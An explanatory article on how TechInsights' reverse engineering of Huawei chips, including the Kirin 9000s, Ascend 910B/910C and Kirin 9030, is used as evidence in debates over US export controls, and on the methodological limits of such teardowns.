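# TechInsights chip teardowns as evidence on export controls: methods and limits

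## What TechInsights does and why export-control debates rely on it

TechInsights, a company in Ottawa, Canada, takes electronic products apart and sells what it learns about the chips inside them, a practice known as reverse engineering, or a teardown. In the simplest teardown, an engineer opens a phone and lists its components. In the teardowns that matter for export controls, a laboratory also strips a chip down to its die, the piece of silicon that carries the circuits, then photographs and measures structures a few nanometres (billionths of a metre) across. Since about 2022, officials, journalists and analysts have used the company's findings on Chinese products, especially those of the electronics group Huawei, to judge whether US restrictions on chip technology are working.

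### How a chip is made

Several companies contribute to a phone processor. A design firm draws up the circuits. Huawei's design arm, HiSilicon, designs Kirin processors for phones, Ascend accelerators for AI and Kunpeng processors for servers. A foundry, which manufactures other firms' designs, then prints the circuits on silicon wafers. Each wafer holds many copies of the chip, called dies. TSMC in Taiwan is the largest foundry, and SMIC is the most advanced in China. Memory makers such as Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea, or CXMT in China, supply the separate chips that hold data while the processor works. A packager mounts the dies, connects them and seals them in a protective case.

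The Kirin 9030, the processor in Huawei's Mate 80 phones of late 2025, combines these contributions in one component. In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) describe a stack consisting, from top to bottom, of memory, a thin wiring layer, the processor die, and a substrate that connects everything to the phone's circuit board. HiSilicon designed the die and SMIC made it. The memory came from Samsung in some of the units Ahmad and Wagner opened and from CXMT in others. A laboratory therefore has to identify the maker of each part separately.

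Foundries give each generation of their manufacturing technology, called a process node, a name such as "7 nm" or "5 nm". A lower number usually means that more transistors fit into the same area and use less power, though one company's 7 nm may differ from another's. The names once corresponded to a real dimension on the chip, but they no longer do. SMIC's own labels, N+1, N+2 and N+3, count steps beyond its 14 nm process. Ahmad and Wagner class N+3 as SMIC's third 7 nm process, but its transistor gates repeat every 57 nm and its finest wires every 32.5 nm.

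Lithography, the printing of patterns onto the wafer with light, largely determines how small a foundry can make a chip's features. The most advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nm, while extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, and export controls prevent it from selling them to China.

A single DUV exposure can print lines that repeat roughly every 80 nm. To get finer lines, a foundry prints a coarse set, coats the sides of each line with a thin film, and etches the original lines away. The film left on both sides forms twice as many lines, and a second round doubles them again. This is one form of multi-patterning. Ahmad and Wagner infer that SMIC uses it to make the fins of its N+3 transistors (the thin ridges of silicon through which the current flows), turning a printed pattern that repeats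 every 128 nm into one that repeats every 32 nm. Every extra step takes time and money and adds a chance of misalignment, but physics does not rule out making a 7 nm chip without EUV. In *Huawei Strikes Back*, an account of TechInsights' best-known teardown, the company's analyst Hutcheson expresses surprise that many people had thought it did.

### The US controls, and why a purchased phone is evidence

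The United States put Huawei on its Entity List in May 2019, so exporters needed a licence to sell it US technology. In 2020 the government extended the restriction to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with US equipment, and TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September. Huawei had been one of TSMC's largest customers, according to Ahmad and Wagner, and the only one on its first EUV process. For the next three years its flagship phones ran on Qualcomm processors limited to 4G. SMIC joined the Entity List in December 2020. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to any Chinese factory producing advanced chips, and sales of the most powerful AI processors. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI processors need. The equipment rules define "advanced" logic chips partly by process node, so the node of a Huawei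 processor matters legally as well as commercially.

Much of the debate about export controls depends on facts that only a few companies know, such as whether SMIC can make chips that the controls were meant to prevent it from making, and whether Huawei's products contain parts that a foreign supplier should not have sold it. Huawei put the Mate 60 Pro phone on sale in August 2023 without naming the maker of its processor, and SMIC publishes no specifications for its most advanced processes.

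TechInsights can get around that silence by buying a Huawei phone from a shop. Huawei cannot change the structure of the die after it leaves the factory, and another laboratory can buy the same model and repeat the work. However, the evidence covers only what Huawei has chosen to sell, and it comes late because a product has to be on sale before anyone can open it.

### The company, its customers and its owners

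TechInsights grew out of MOSAID, an Ottawa firm that began dissecting memory chips and producing detailed diagrams of their circuits in the 1980s, according to Ottawa Business Journal's *Intelligent move*. MOSAID spun the business off in 1989 as Semiconductor Insights, which later became TechInsights. TechInsights says it began as an engineering consultancy. In 2016 it merged with Chipworks, another Ottawa reverse-engineering firm.

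Patents explain much of the demand for this kind of work, and TechInsights' merger announcement gave prominence to patent licensing and litigation. A patent owner who suspects that a competitor has copied an invention usually cannot tell from the outside of the product, but a laboratory can open the chip and compare what it finds with the wording of the patent. TechInsights sells that service alongside competitive intelligence on how chipmakers' rivals build their products, and a data platform with benchmarks, cost estimates and schematics. When the investment firm Oakley Capital bought into TechInsights in 2017, Private Equity Wire's *Oakley Capital acquires TechInsights* reported that the company's customers included the ten largest semiconductor companies. *TechInsights Wiki* (Nenni, 2023) also lists licensing firms, investors and government agencies.

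This history is a reason to take TechInsights' measurements seriously. In a patent dispute, the opposing side can hire experts, open the same chip and challenge the evidence. Chipmakers can compare a report on their own products with what they already know. Neither check applies to the company's views on whether sanctions are succeeding.

Oakley took its majority stake in May 2017 through its third fund, which expected to invest $49.9 million. In December 2021, it agreed to sell that stake for about 18.8 times its investment (CVC, *Oakley agrees sale of TechInsights and follow on investment*, 2021). The main buyer was Oakley's own Fund IV, which took a majority alongside management and the growth funds of CVC, a larger private equity firm. The deal closed in March 2022. By then TechInsights was also buying market-research firms, including VLSI, where Hutcheson had been chief executive, and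 Strategy Analytics, which added coverage of the wireless and car industries (CVC, *TechInsights acquires Strategy Analytics*, 2022).

In June 2026 Ahmad and Wagner of SemiAnalysis, a competitor, wrote that TechInsights was "currently being sold", but Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A* noted that nobody had officially confirmed it. By early December 2026 no buyer had come forward publicly. An August copy of Oakley Capital's *TechInsights* page listed the investment as current. A QuotedData research note from the same month also treated TechInsights as part of the portfolio. The note is weak evidence because Oakley's stock-market-listed fund paid for it and it also names vLex, whose sale DirectorsTalk had already reported in *Oakley Capital Investments posts solid 2025 performance and expands AI-focused strategy*.

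Oakley Capital Investments, a listed fund, announced in its *Partial Asset Sale and Q3 2026 Trading update* an October 2026 sale of 23% of its interest in Fund IV and parts of its interests in four other Oakley funds. This changes who has money in Fund IV but does not transfer Fund IV's stake in TechInsights. A sale of TechInsights itself may still be under way, since such processes are usually private until they end.

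### Public summaries and paid reports

Under Oakley, TechInsights moved from one-off projects to subscriptions. Oakley's page gives the recurring share of revenue as 80% in one place and 65% in another, presumably because only one figure was updated. Either way, the company depends on selling its detailed reports and has little reason to give them away.

Readers without a subscription can see only part of Hutcheson's article on the Mate 60 Pro. The free text reports that the phone's processor is a 7 nm chip, that features on the die had the "fingerprints" of SMIC's manufacturing, and that the standard cells (the small repeating blocks from which designers assemble logic circuits) are shorter than on SMIC's N+1 process. It gives no cell height for either process. Hutcheson asks how the team concluded that SMIC had made the chip, but the free text never explains which features pointed to SMIC.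 It does include much of the article's opinion, such as an argument that sanctions deprive leading companies of the sales that pay for their research.

Most people learned of the finding from the news. TechInsights took apart the Mate 60 Pro for Bloomberg News, which published the result in early September 2023, and opened a Huawei laptop for Bloomberg in January 2024. Bloomberg gets an exclusive backed by laboratory work, and TechInsights gets publicity. But a news story has room for only a conclusion and a few quotations, not the microscope images and tables behind them. Other outlets then repeated Bloomberg's report, so dozens of articles on the Mate 60 Pro rest on one laboratory's examination and do not independently confirm it.

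Subscribers can check more of TechInsights' work than the public can, and some are chipmakers with their own laboratories. That probably makes TechInsights somewhat more careful, because a customer who caught a serious error might cancel. The public benefits less, since a chipmaker that finds a mistake in a confidential report has no particular reason to announce it.

### Obtaining samples, and the Chinese listing

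To tear down a consumer product, TechInsights first buys one. The Mate 60 Pro reached its Ottawa laboratory less than a week after going on sale in China, according to Hutcheson. Buying more than one version also helps. Ahmad and Wagner found only Samsung memory in the Kirin 9030 Pro, then opened the 16 GB Pro Max models and learned that Huawei was also using CXMT memory. AI processors are harder to get. Huawei sells them to data-centre operators and other businesses, so a laboratory depends on someone who already has one.

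On 9 October 2025, China's Ministry of Commerce put TechInsights and its subsidiaries on its "unreliable entity" list. This came within days of a Bloomberg report on foreign components that TechInsights had found in Huawei's Ascend processors. The ministry accused the organisations it listed that day of, among other things, helping foreign governments suppress Chinese companies. It barred TechInsights from trading with China or making new investments there. It also barred organisations and individuals in China from doing business or cooperating with the company, and in particular from transferring data or providing sensitive information to it.

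The listing formally cuts off the ordinary ways of getting a Chinese product to Ottawa, but Huawei sells phones in very large numbers, and the ministry has little power over a reseller abroad who passes one on. The listing is more likely to hinder access to AI processors, because each sample has fewer possible sources, and conversations with engineers and suppliers in China, who now take a legal risk by talking.

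The listing did not end TechInsights' work on Huawei. The company has published an analysis of the Kirin 9030 that confirms SMIC's N+3 process. That work must have come after the listing, because the Mate 80 phones went on sale in late November 2025, and Ahmad and Wagner found an early November packaging date on the CXMT memory in one they examined.

### A rival laboratory

For most of this period, anyone who doubted a TechInsights finding had few other sources to check it against. On 14 June 2026 SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm known until then mainly for its newsletter, announced a teardown laboratory in Hillsboro, Oregon. The firm had spent about 18 months building the laboratory and had already earned money from examining data-centre chips. The laboratory's first public report was the Kirin 9030 study by Ahmad and Wagner.

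The report also advertises SemiAnalysis's own teardowns, inviting readers several times to commission one. It asserts that TechInsights has had "virtually no credible competition for decades" and has underinvested in equipment as a result. It also claims that SemiAnalysis has higher revenue than TechInsights. Ahmad and Wagner give no figures for these claims. SemiAnalysis gains if customers doubt TechInsights, particularly while TechInsights' ownership is in question, so its remarks about its competitor deserve more caution than its measurements.

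The measurements are the more useful part for outsiders. SemiAnalysis reserves some material for paying readers, including its analysis of the manufacturing steps, but it published the main dimensions of N+3 for free, with many of the microscope images. It also disclosed that the figures for the transistor fins come from "a handful of cuts", and Ahmad and Wagner advise treating the absolute values as approximate. Both laboratories assign the Kirin 9030 to SMIC's N+3. Agreement between two competitors is better evidence than one laboratory's finding, although SemiAnalysis did not work blind. It also had no Kirin 9020 of its own, so it compared the new chip with die photographs from an outside source, Kurnal.

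## Identifying the foundry and the memory supplier

A laboratory trying to identify a chip's maker starts with non-destructive examination, because most later steps destroy the part they examine. Torrance and James described the procedure in *The State-of-the-Art in IC Reverse Engineering* in 2009, when both worked at Chipworks, now part of TechInsights. The chips in their examples are older and have larger features than any in a current Huawei phone, but the main steps still apply.

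### From the package to the transistors

Analysts first photograph the circuit board and list its components. The markings on a chip's package usually include a part number and a date code, which gives the week and year of packaging. X-rays then show what is inside the package. In an iPod nano, Torrance and James found that each 64-gigabit memory chip was a pair of stacked packages with four dies in each. These steps don't damage the sample, but they provide only weak evidence of which foundry made a processor. The name on the package is normally the design firm's, and a dishonest reseller can print new markings on an old part.

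Technicians next remove the package. They dissolve ordinary plastic packages in acid, which leaves the die unharmed, and open ceramic ones with heat or mechanical tools. Removal destroys the outside markings and usually leaves the chip unable to run, so any performance tests have to come first.

A photograph of the bare die shows its area, the layout of its main blocks and any lettering in the metal. Lettering on a processor tends to identify the design but not the factory that made it. It is more useful on memory, because companies such as Samsung manufacture the memory they design. Ahmad and Wagner photographed the letters "SEC", for Samsung Electronics, on a memory die from a Mate 80 phone.

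For an unfamiliar chip, Torrance and James recommend cutting through the die before stripping any layers. A scanning electron microscope (SEM) images the cut face, and a transmission electron microscope (TEM) sends electrons through a very thin slice to resolve finer detail. The cut shows the thickness of every layer and the shape of the transistors. In a 65 nm Texas Instruments phone chip, the metal layers were 0.15 to 1.4 micrometres thick, and the insulating film under the transistor gates was 2.2 nm thick. The electron beam also makes atoms in the sample emit X-rays at energies characteristic of each element, so the analysts could tell whether the wiring was copper or aluminium and identify the thin barrier films around it. Cutting ruins the die and shows only the places the cut passes through.

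Delayering instead exposes one whole layer at a time. Technicians remove material with plasma, liquid chemicals and polishing, and must keep the surface flat throughout. Torrance and James say a modern laboratory has more than a hundred removal recipes. They also call for a separate sample at each metal layer and another at the level of the transistor gates, so a chip with twelve metal layers would use up thirteen dies. An automated microscope takes thousands of pictures of each layer, often overnight, and software stitches them together. Identifying a foundry rarely takes the full set of samples, but because each sample uses up a die, a laboratory with a single AI processor has to choose what it wants to know.

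The foundry's name doesn't appear in any of the images from these steps, so analysts identify it by comparing the processor with chips whose maker they already know. They can compare the order and thickness of the layers, the materials, the shape of the transistors and the layout of the memory cells. They can also compare the structures that foundries add to customers' designs, such as alignment marks and filler patterns. TechInsights has decades of earlier teardowns to compare against, which is probably its greatest advantage over a newcomer. The method works best when those teardowns include a chip made with the same process. The first chip from a new process requires more inference, as TechInsights found in 2022.

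### The MinerVa Bitcoin miner

The MinerVa machine contained a chip designed to mine Bitcoin. TechInsights wrote in *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner* that SMIC "appears to have used 7nm technology", the most advanced it had seen from the foundry. It added that the chip might lead to a "true" 7 nm process, with scaled-down memory cells as well as logic. Mining repeats one calculation an enormous number of times and needs little built-in memory, so the chip was a poor test of whether SMIC could make a phone processor, which needs a lot.

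After further work, TechInsights dropped the word "appears". Its *Comparison confirms that SMIC reaches 7nm without access to western equipment* reported "many similarities" between SMIC's process and TSMC's 7 nm process, and offered subscribers a separate report comparing the two. Much of the press coverage called SMIC's process a close copy of TSMC's.

When SMIC and TSMC chips are so alike, an analyst needs evidence to attribute one to SMIC rather than TSMC. TechInsights' free pages don't include any, but Ahmad and Wagner's comparison of two later processes, SMIC's N+3 and TSMC's N6, gives examples. The gate spacing is the same in both, but SMIC's fins were about 9.5 times as tall as they were wide, against 7.8 times for TSMC's. SMIC also places the electrical contact to each gate directly above the working part of the transistor, while in the TSMC chip the contact sits off to one side.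 The foundry's process determines these details, so a chip designer cannot easily change them from one product to the next.

A teardown alone cannot establish whether SMIC copied TSMC. Engineers with similar machines and the same physical limits will reach some of the same solutions independently. They can also read patents and conference papers, hire people from a competitor, or take apart the competitor's chips, which Torrance and James note that US law expressly permits for analysis. Theft of trade secrets could produce the same structure. An investigator would need documents, emails or witnesses to tell these explanations apart. Much of what is hardest to copy is also missing from the finished die, such as the temperatures, gas flows and timings of hundreds of manufacturing steps.

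TechInsights' own headline overstated the finding in a different way, by saying that SMIC had succeeded without any Western equipment or technology. The text beneath it accurately describes sanctions on "the most advanced equipment". A die doesn't identify the machines that made it, and SMIC has certainly had Western ones. In February 2026 the US company Applied Materials agreed to pay more than $252 million over 56 unlawful shipments of chipmaking equipment to SMIC, according to Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026).

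### The Kirin 9000s in the Mate 60 Pro

About fourteen months after MinerVa, TechInsights examined a phone processor, the Kirin 9000s in the Mate 60 Pro. It reported a die area of 107 mm², about 2% more than the 105 mm² Kirin 9000 that TSMC had made for Huawei before the cutoff. A leftover Kirin 9000 would have measured 105 mm², so Huawei had not simply put an old die in a new phone. The difference in area does not show who made the new chip, because HiSilicon could in principle have ordered a redesign from any foundry willing to make it.

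To identify the foundry, TechInsights relied on undisclosed "fingerprints" on the die. It determined the process generation separately, by measuring the chip's structures. Early results showed structures finer than those of SMIC's 14 nm process and coarser than those the company had seen at 5 nm. Further measurements of the gates, fins and lowest wiring layers put the chip at 7 nm. The two findings support each other, because TechInsights already had SMIC's 7 nm process in its library from the Bitcoin miner, and a second generation was the natural next step.

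According to the announcement, TechInsights had done the whole analysis in the previous 24 hours. That is enough time for photographs and some cross-sections, but hardly for a full set of delayered samples, and TechInsights continued to work on the chip afterwards. *SMIC 7nm N+2 in Huawei Mate 60 Pro* calls the processor the first commercial chip TechInsights had found from a Chinese foundry at this level that included the memory cells a complete phone processor needs. This answered the doubt MinerVa had left open. The attribution to SMIC has held up well, and Ahmad and Wagner also place the Kirin 9000s on SMIC's N+2.

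### The Kirin 9006C and the use of date codes

A few months later the same methods disproved a rumour about the Kirin 9006C, the processor in Huawei's new Qingyun L540 laptop. Some industry observers believed that SMIC had made it at 5 nm, which would have been a second large advance within months.

TechInsights took the laptop apart in January 2024, and its *Huawei Qingyun L540 Laptop* attributed the processor to TSMC "with high confidence". The process and the stack of wiring layers matched those TechInsights had already recorded in the Kirin 9000, and the package was similar. This is a stronger kind of attribution than the one for MinerVa, because the analysts could compare the processor with a known TSMC chip of the same family. Bloomberg reported that SMIC's shares fell 2% in Hong Kong on the news.

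The processor's date code was week 35 of 2020, the last week of August, shortly before TSMC's shipments to Huawei ended. Huawei had therefore probably bought the processor before sanctions cut off its supply and kept it for three years. Bloomberg noted that Huawei had been stockpiling chips but said it was unclear how the company had obtained this one.

A date code records when a chip was packaged, and a company can store bare dies for years before packaging them. A genuine code therefore shows only the latest date at which a foundry could have made the die. Recent codes are less helpful, since a processor packaged in 2025 may contain a die from 2025, 2023 or earlier.

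### Memory, and the trouble with one sample

TechInsights also found memory from the South Korean company SK Hynix in the Mate 60 Pro. SK Hynix said it no longer did business with Huawei. The memory showed that Huawei's flagship still used foreign parts, although its processor was evidence that Chinese manufacturing had advanced.

It is easier to identify who made a memory chip than who made a processor, but harder to trace how the memory chip reached the phone. A foundry makes a Kirin die to fill an order for that particular design. Phone memory is a standard product that manufacturers sell to many customers and distributors, so a Samsung or SK Hynix part in a Huawei phone may have changed hands several times.

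Ahmad and Wagner used the markings on the Samsung memory dies in Huawei's Mate 80 series to identify them as a 12-gigabit part, the K4L2E165YD, from a manufacturing generation that has shipped in volume only since 2022. Huawei could not have stockpiled the part before the 2020 restrictions, so somebody supplied it later. The part number does not show who supplied it or whether they had a licence.

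Ahmad and Wagner attributed the Chinese memory to CXMT using a package marking and an X-ray scan. They estimated the size of the dies from the scan and calculated a density of about 0.3 gibibits per square millimetre, which is consistent with CXMT's known process. The packaging date was close to the phones' release, which suggests that the memory came from current supply.

A single teardown can prove that Huawei used a supplier, but it takes many to make a good case that Huawei did not. The 16 GB Mate 80 Pro Max, for example, came with either maker's memory, so someone who opened one phone and found Samsung memory could have wrongly concluded that Huawei had no domestic source for that model. If a supplier's memory is in a share *s* of the phones, the chance of missing it in *n* randomly chosen phones is (1 − *s*)ⁿ. A supplier with a fifth of the phones would be missed 80% of the time with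 one sample and 11% of the time with ten. Phones from one shop may also come from the same production batch, which would make a miss more likely.

### TSMC dies in Huawei's AI processors

In October 2024 it emerged that TechInsights had found a TSMC die in an Ascend 910B, then Huawei's leading AI processor. TechInsights' report was not public, and Bloomberg's *Huawei Technologies' Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024) relied on people familiar with it. TSMC repeated that it had supplied nothing to Huawei since mid-September 2020. Huawei said it had produced no chips through TSMC since the 2020 rules took effect and had "never launched the 910B chip", although the processor had appeared in servers as early as 2022.

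As in the laptop case, Huawei might have stockpiled dies before the cutoff, since TSMC had made the original Ascend 910 in 2019. Another customer might also have ordered the dies and passed them on to Huawei. The die's structure is consistent with both explanations, and Bloomberg could not establish when or how Huawei had acquired it.

TSMC was better placed to find out, since it knows which designs it has made and for whom. According to The Japan Times (2024), TechInsights told TSMC about the die before publishing, and TSMC then notified the US Commerce Department. DIGITIMES Asia's *TSMC flags potential Huawei chip violation to US, raising export control concerns* gives a different trigger, a suspicious order for a chip resembling the Ascend, though both accounts may be true. TSMC also stopped shipments to a customer it did not name. The Korea Times cautioned at the time, in *TSMC tech in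 Huawei's AI chips raises questions about 'porous' supply chain* (2024), that outsiders could not be certain the dies TechInsights had found came through that customer.

People with knowledge of the investigation told Reuters that a chip TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese design firm, matched the one in the 910B (Claims Journal, *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say*, 2025). Sophgo had denied any business relationship with Huawei. TSMC wrote only that a customer's chip "might have been diverted" in its annual report (quoted in Wccftech, *TSMC Confirms It Notified US About Shipping Chip To Banned Company*). It also warned that a foundry has only a limited view of where its chips end up (Taipei Times, 2025).

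In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending China chips of 7 nm or better that could be used for AI. In January 2025 it blacklisted Sophgo and PowerAir, a Singapore company that the South China Morning Post had linked to the possible diversion. That month it also issued the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, which requires foundries to presume that an advanced chip needs an export licence unless they have carried out specified checks.

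That rule is now in some doubt because it depends on a worldwide licence requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration said in May 2025 it would not enforce. Senator Elizabeth Warren argued in a July 2026 letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), that this decision had reopened the route Huawei used. Alper reported for Reuters that in August the Republican chairman of the House China committee, John Moolenaar, also pressed the administration to ensure foundries do not supply untrusted Chinese firms.

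TechInsights later examined the next Ascend processor, the 910C, which combines two 910B dies in one package. It had received the processor by August 2025, according to TechInsights (2025). In October it disclosed that TSMC had made the dies and that the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) was HBM2E, an older type. One sample had Samsung's memory and another had SK Hynix's, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025).

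This finding is consistent with Huawei putting stockpiled TSMC dies in new processors, so it does not prove that the dies were still reaching Huawei a year after the scandal. TSMC said the dies appeared to be the ones TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, and that it had since stopped making them. TSMC has an interest in defending itself, but its account fits what SemiAnalysis analysts told Bloomberg, that Huawei was drawing on a stockpile.

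### Manufacture, sale and smuggling

Several outlets drew a stronger conclusion. Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C* reported that the teardown confirmed the presence of "smuggled" TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix production. TechInsights had identified the manufacturers, but microscopy cannot show that the parts were smuggled because it cannot establish who sold them, when, to whom or under what licence.

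Reuters' sources, TSMC's own disclosure and the blacklisting of Sophgo together make a strong case that Huawei got the TSMC dies through an intermediary. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, told Reuters that TSMC should not have made a chip of that design for any company headquartered in China. His judgment depends on who the customer was as well as on the chip.

The case for a violation is much weaker for the memory. The United States did not restrict HBM sales to China as a whole until December 2024, and news of the plan had leaked in August. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* quotes an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, which concludes that Huawei had "ample time" to buy HBM legally. This may be too generous, because the older restrictions on Huawei itself could still have covered a sale to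 another Chinese buyer acting on its behalf. Samsung and SK Hynix both said that they complied with US rules. Without purchase records, finding their memory in a chip does not show whether it was sold lawfully to a third party or whether a reseller or someone further up the chain broke the rules.

Notebookcheck and SamMobile (2025) both added that TSMC had been fined $1 billion. Reuters had reported in April 2025 only that the penalty could be $1 billion or more, and that the government had taken no public action. The rules allow a fine of up to twice the value of the transactions. Fenwick ranked Applied Materials' $252 million settlement in February 2026 as the second-highest penalty in the history of the Commerce bureau that enforces export controls. The highest was presumably the $300 million that the hard drive maker Seagate paid in 2023 for shipments to Huawei. If TSMC had already been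 fined $1 billion, the Applied Materials penalty would have ranked third.

Officials have made the same leap. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary that the House Select Committee on China (2025) released in December 2025, Moolenaar cited the 910C teardown as evidence that Huawei's flagship AI chip "was not made in China". Bloomberg had reported foreign components in "at least some" of the processors and described Huawei's efforts to have more of them made locally. Moolenaar also called the affair a "blatant violation" and praised the Commerce Department for holding TSMC accountable. For that last point, he cited the Reuters article on TSMC's possible fine.

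## Measuring the process node and transistor density

After attributing a chip to SMIC, analysts work out how advanced the process is by measuring a few distances, each tens or hundreds of nanometres long, in microscope images of a cut die. The best public example is the Kirin 9030. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025), published on 11 December, assigns the chip to N+3 and describes that process as a scaled-down version of SMIC's 7 nm technology. TechInsights published *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro (SMIC N+3) Huawei Mate 80 Process Analysis* (2026) in March and later *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis*, which reconstructs the manufacturing steps. The free summaries of all three omit the measurements, so the public numbers come from the study Ahmad and Wagner published in June 2026.

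### Reading a cross-section

The fins of the transistors run in parallel lines, and the gates that switch the current on and off cross them at right angles. Ahmad and Wagner therefore cut the die in two directions. A cut across the fins shows the fins end-on, along with the wires that run parallel to them in metal layers 0 and 2. A cut across the gates shows the gates and the wires in layers 1 and 3. (Layer 0 is the lowest.)

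A pitch is the distance from one feature to the same point on the next, so it includes both the feature and the gap beside it. Measuring across several pitches and dividing by their number gives a more precise result. One of Ahmad and Wagner's gate images is 321 nm wide, enough for five gate pitches. A 5 nm error in measuring those five pitches would make the calculated pitch wrong by 1 nm.

Cell height takes a little more interpretation. Logic circuits sit in rows with a power wire along each edge, and the cell height is the distance from one power wire to the next. In the Kirin 9030 the power wires are easy to recognise because they are 55 nm wide, more than twice the width of the signal wires between them. Ahmad and Wagner found a cell height of 228 nm in all three types of CPU core. The fin spacing provides a rough check. Each row has two pairs of fins, with a pitch of about 32 nm within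 each pair and alternating distances of 78 and 88 nm between pairs. The two pitches and two distances add up to 230 nm, 2 nm more than the reported height.

An analyst can also misidentify the circuit that a cross-section passes through. While looking for logic in the graphics processor, Ahmad and Wagner found rows with three fins of one transistor type and five of the other, which looked like an unusual cell design. An analysis of the chemical elements showed that the cut went through a block of built-in memory (SRAM) next to the logic.

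For comparison, the teardown also covered MediaTek's Helio G99, a budget phone chip that TSMC makes on N6, an improved 7 nm process. The N+2 dimensions below are calculated from the reported percentage changes between N+2 and N+3.

| | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch (nm) | 63 | 57 | 57 |
| Cell height (nm) | 252 | 228 | 240 |
| Metal 0 pitch (nm) | 40 | 32.5 | 40 |
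| Metal 1 pitch (nm) | 42 | 38 | 57 |
| Metal 2 pitch (nm) | 42 | 40 | 40 |
| Metal 3 pitch (nm) | 44 | 44 | 40 |
| Density (MTr/mm²) | 92.8 | 113.4 | 107.7 |

Some of the N6 readings differ from the accepted values. Ahmad and Wagner measured a fin pitch of 34 nm, while other sources generally list 33. They measured about 43 nm for metal 2, where the process allows 40, and suspect this reading is high because the wires in that spot were sparse. These errors of 1 to 3 nm on a well-known process suggest how much to trust readings on an unfamiliar one.

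### Calculating density

Dividing a chip's transistor count by its area is a poor way to compare processes, because the result depends on how much memory the designer included and how fast the chip has to run. Mark Bohr, in *Let’s clear up the node naming mess*, proposed a fairer measure while directing process architecture at Intel. It uses two standard cells that appear in almost every design. One is a two-input NAND gate, a very simple logic circuit, and the other is a scan flip-flop, a larger circuit that stores one bit. The NAND gate gets a weight of 60% and the flip-flop 40%:

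density = 0.6 × (NAND transistors ÷ NAND area) + 0.4 × (flip-flop transistors ÷ flip-flop area)

The area of a cell is its height multiplied by its width, and its width is a whole number of gate pitches. A NAND gate has four transistors and takes up three gate pitches, two for its gates and one to isolate it from the next cell. If the flip-flop has 32 transistors over 19 pitches, the formula becomes:

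density = (0.6 × 4/3 + 0.4 × 32/19) ÷ (gate pitch × cell height) = 1.474 ÷ (gate pitch × cell height)

For N+3, 57 nm × 228 nm is 12,996 nm². Dividing 1.474 by that area and converting the units gives 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre. The same calculation gives 107.7 for N6 and 92.8 for N+2.

Ahmad and Wagner publish densities but not the transistor counts behind them, so the counts used here are inferred from their results. The inferred counts reproduce the published figures for N+3, N6 and two hypothetical successors to N+3 (137.8 for a 54 × 198 nm cell and 163.6 for 53 × 170 nm). Merritt (2017) reported in *Intel Unveils 10, 22nm Processes* that Intel's cell had as many as 25 active gates, so Intel may have used a different flip-flop. WikiChip's dimensions and density for Intel's 10 nm process imply a constant of 1.48, which a contributor to Nenni's forum thread *2nm Leaked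 Logic Density Comparison from X (Rapidus TSMC, Intel Samsung)* also offers as a shortcut. Using 1.48 would raise N+3's density only to 113.9.

The gap between cells matters more. Older processes isolated neighbouring cells with two gate pitches instead of one. If N+3 did the same, each cell would be one pitch wider and the density would fall to about 95, even with the same gate pitch and cell height. Jones (2017), in *Intel Manufacturing Day*, reported that Intel gained about 20% from switching to a single pitch. An analyst therefore has to examine the boundaries between cells as well as measure gate pitch and cell height.

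Small measurement errors can account for much of SMIC's lead over N6. If N+3's true gate pitch could differ from the reading by 1 nm and its cell height by 2 nm, its density would lie between about 110.5 and 116.4. The same errors would put N6 between 105.0 and 110.6, so the two ranges just overlap. SMIC's 5% lead comes from a 12 nm difference in cell height. An error in the microscope's calibration would affect both chips equally and leave their order unchanged, but an error specific to one cut could change it. Errors of this size are much too small to explain the 22% improvement over N+2.

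Estimates by different analysts can differ by far more than 5%. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that N+3 is 38% less dense than the densest version of Intel's 18A process, which implies about 184 million transistors per square millimetre for 18A. All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap* quotes a TechInsights figure of about 238 for the same process and warns that density figures depend on the assumed mix of cells. A ranking that used one firm's figure for N+3 and the other's for 18A would be close to meaningless.

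The formula also describes an idealised block of logic, without SRAM or analogue circuits. WikiChip notes that real designs need extra space around areas that run hot. Multiplying 113.4 by the Kirin 9030's area of roughly 140 mm² therefore does not give its transistor count. Finished SRAM circuits can also fall short of their theoretical density. Ahmad and Wagner found that the Kirin 9030's system-level cache reached 66% of the density that its memory cells alone would allow, though that limit was an estimate.

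### Inferring how SMIC printed the pattern

One round of film-and-etch patterning brings the finest DUV lines from about 80 nm apart to about 40 nm. Metal 1 and metal 2 on N+3, at 38 and 40 nm, are close to the limit for one round. Metal 0, at 32.5 nm, is too fine for one, so Ahmad and Wagner infer that SMIC used two rounds, called quadruple patterning. The line widths support this inference because they alternate between about 21.5 and 24 nm, the kind of regular variation that repeated film-and-etch steps leave.

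The fins were harder to explain. Their spacing in the CPU cores was consistent with a complicated starting pattern that alternated between pitches of 110 and 120 nm. Ahmad and Wagner considered this unusual and looked for a simpler pattern that would also produce the fins in the SRAM. A single 128 nm pattern, divided by four, fitted both the CPU and the SRAM. Someone who had cut only the CPU could not have chosen between the two explanations with much confidence.

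These measurements do not identify the light source. Ahmad and Wagner say that they do not assign any layer to EUV from their cross-sections, and that they can distinguish only double from quadruple patterning. TSMC uses EUV for several layers of N6, yet the fine wires in their N6 reference chip had pitches of around 40 nm, which DUV with double patterning could also produce. The belief that SMIC made N+3 without EUV therefore rests partly on the ban on selling EUV machines to SMIC.

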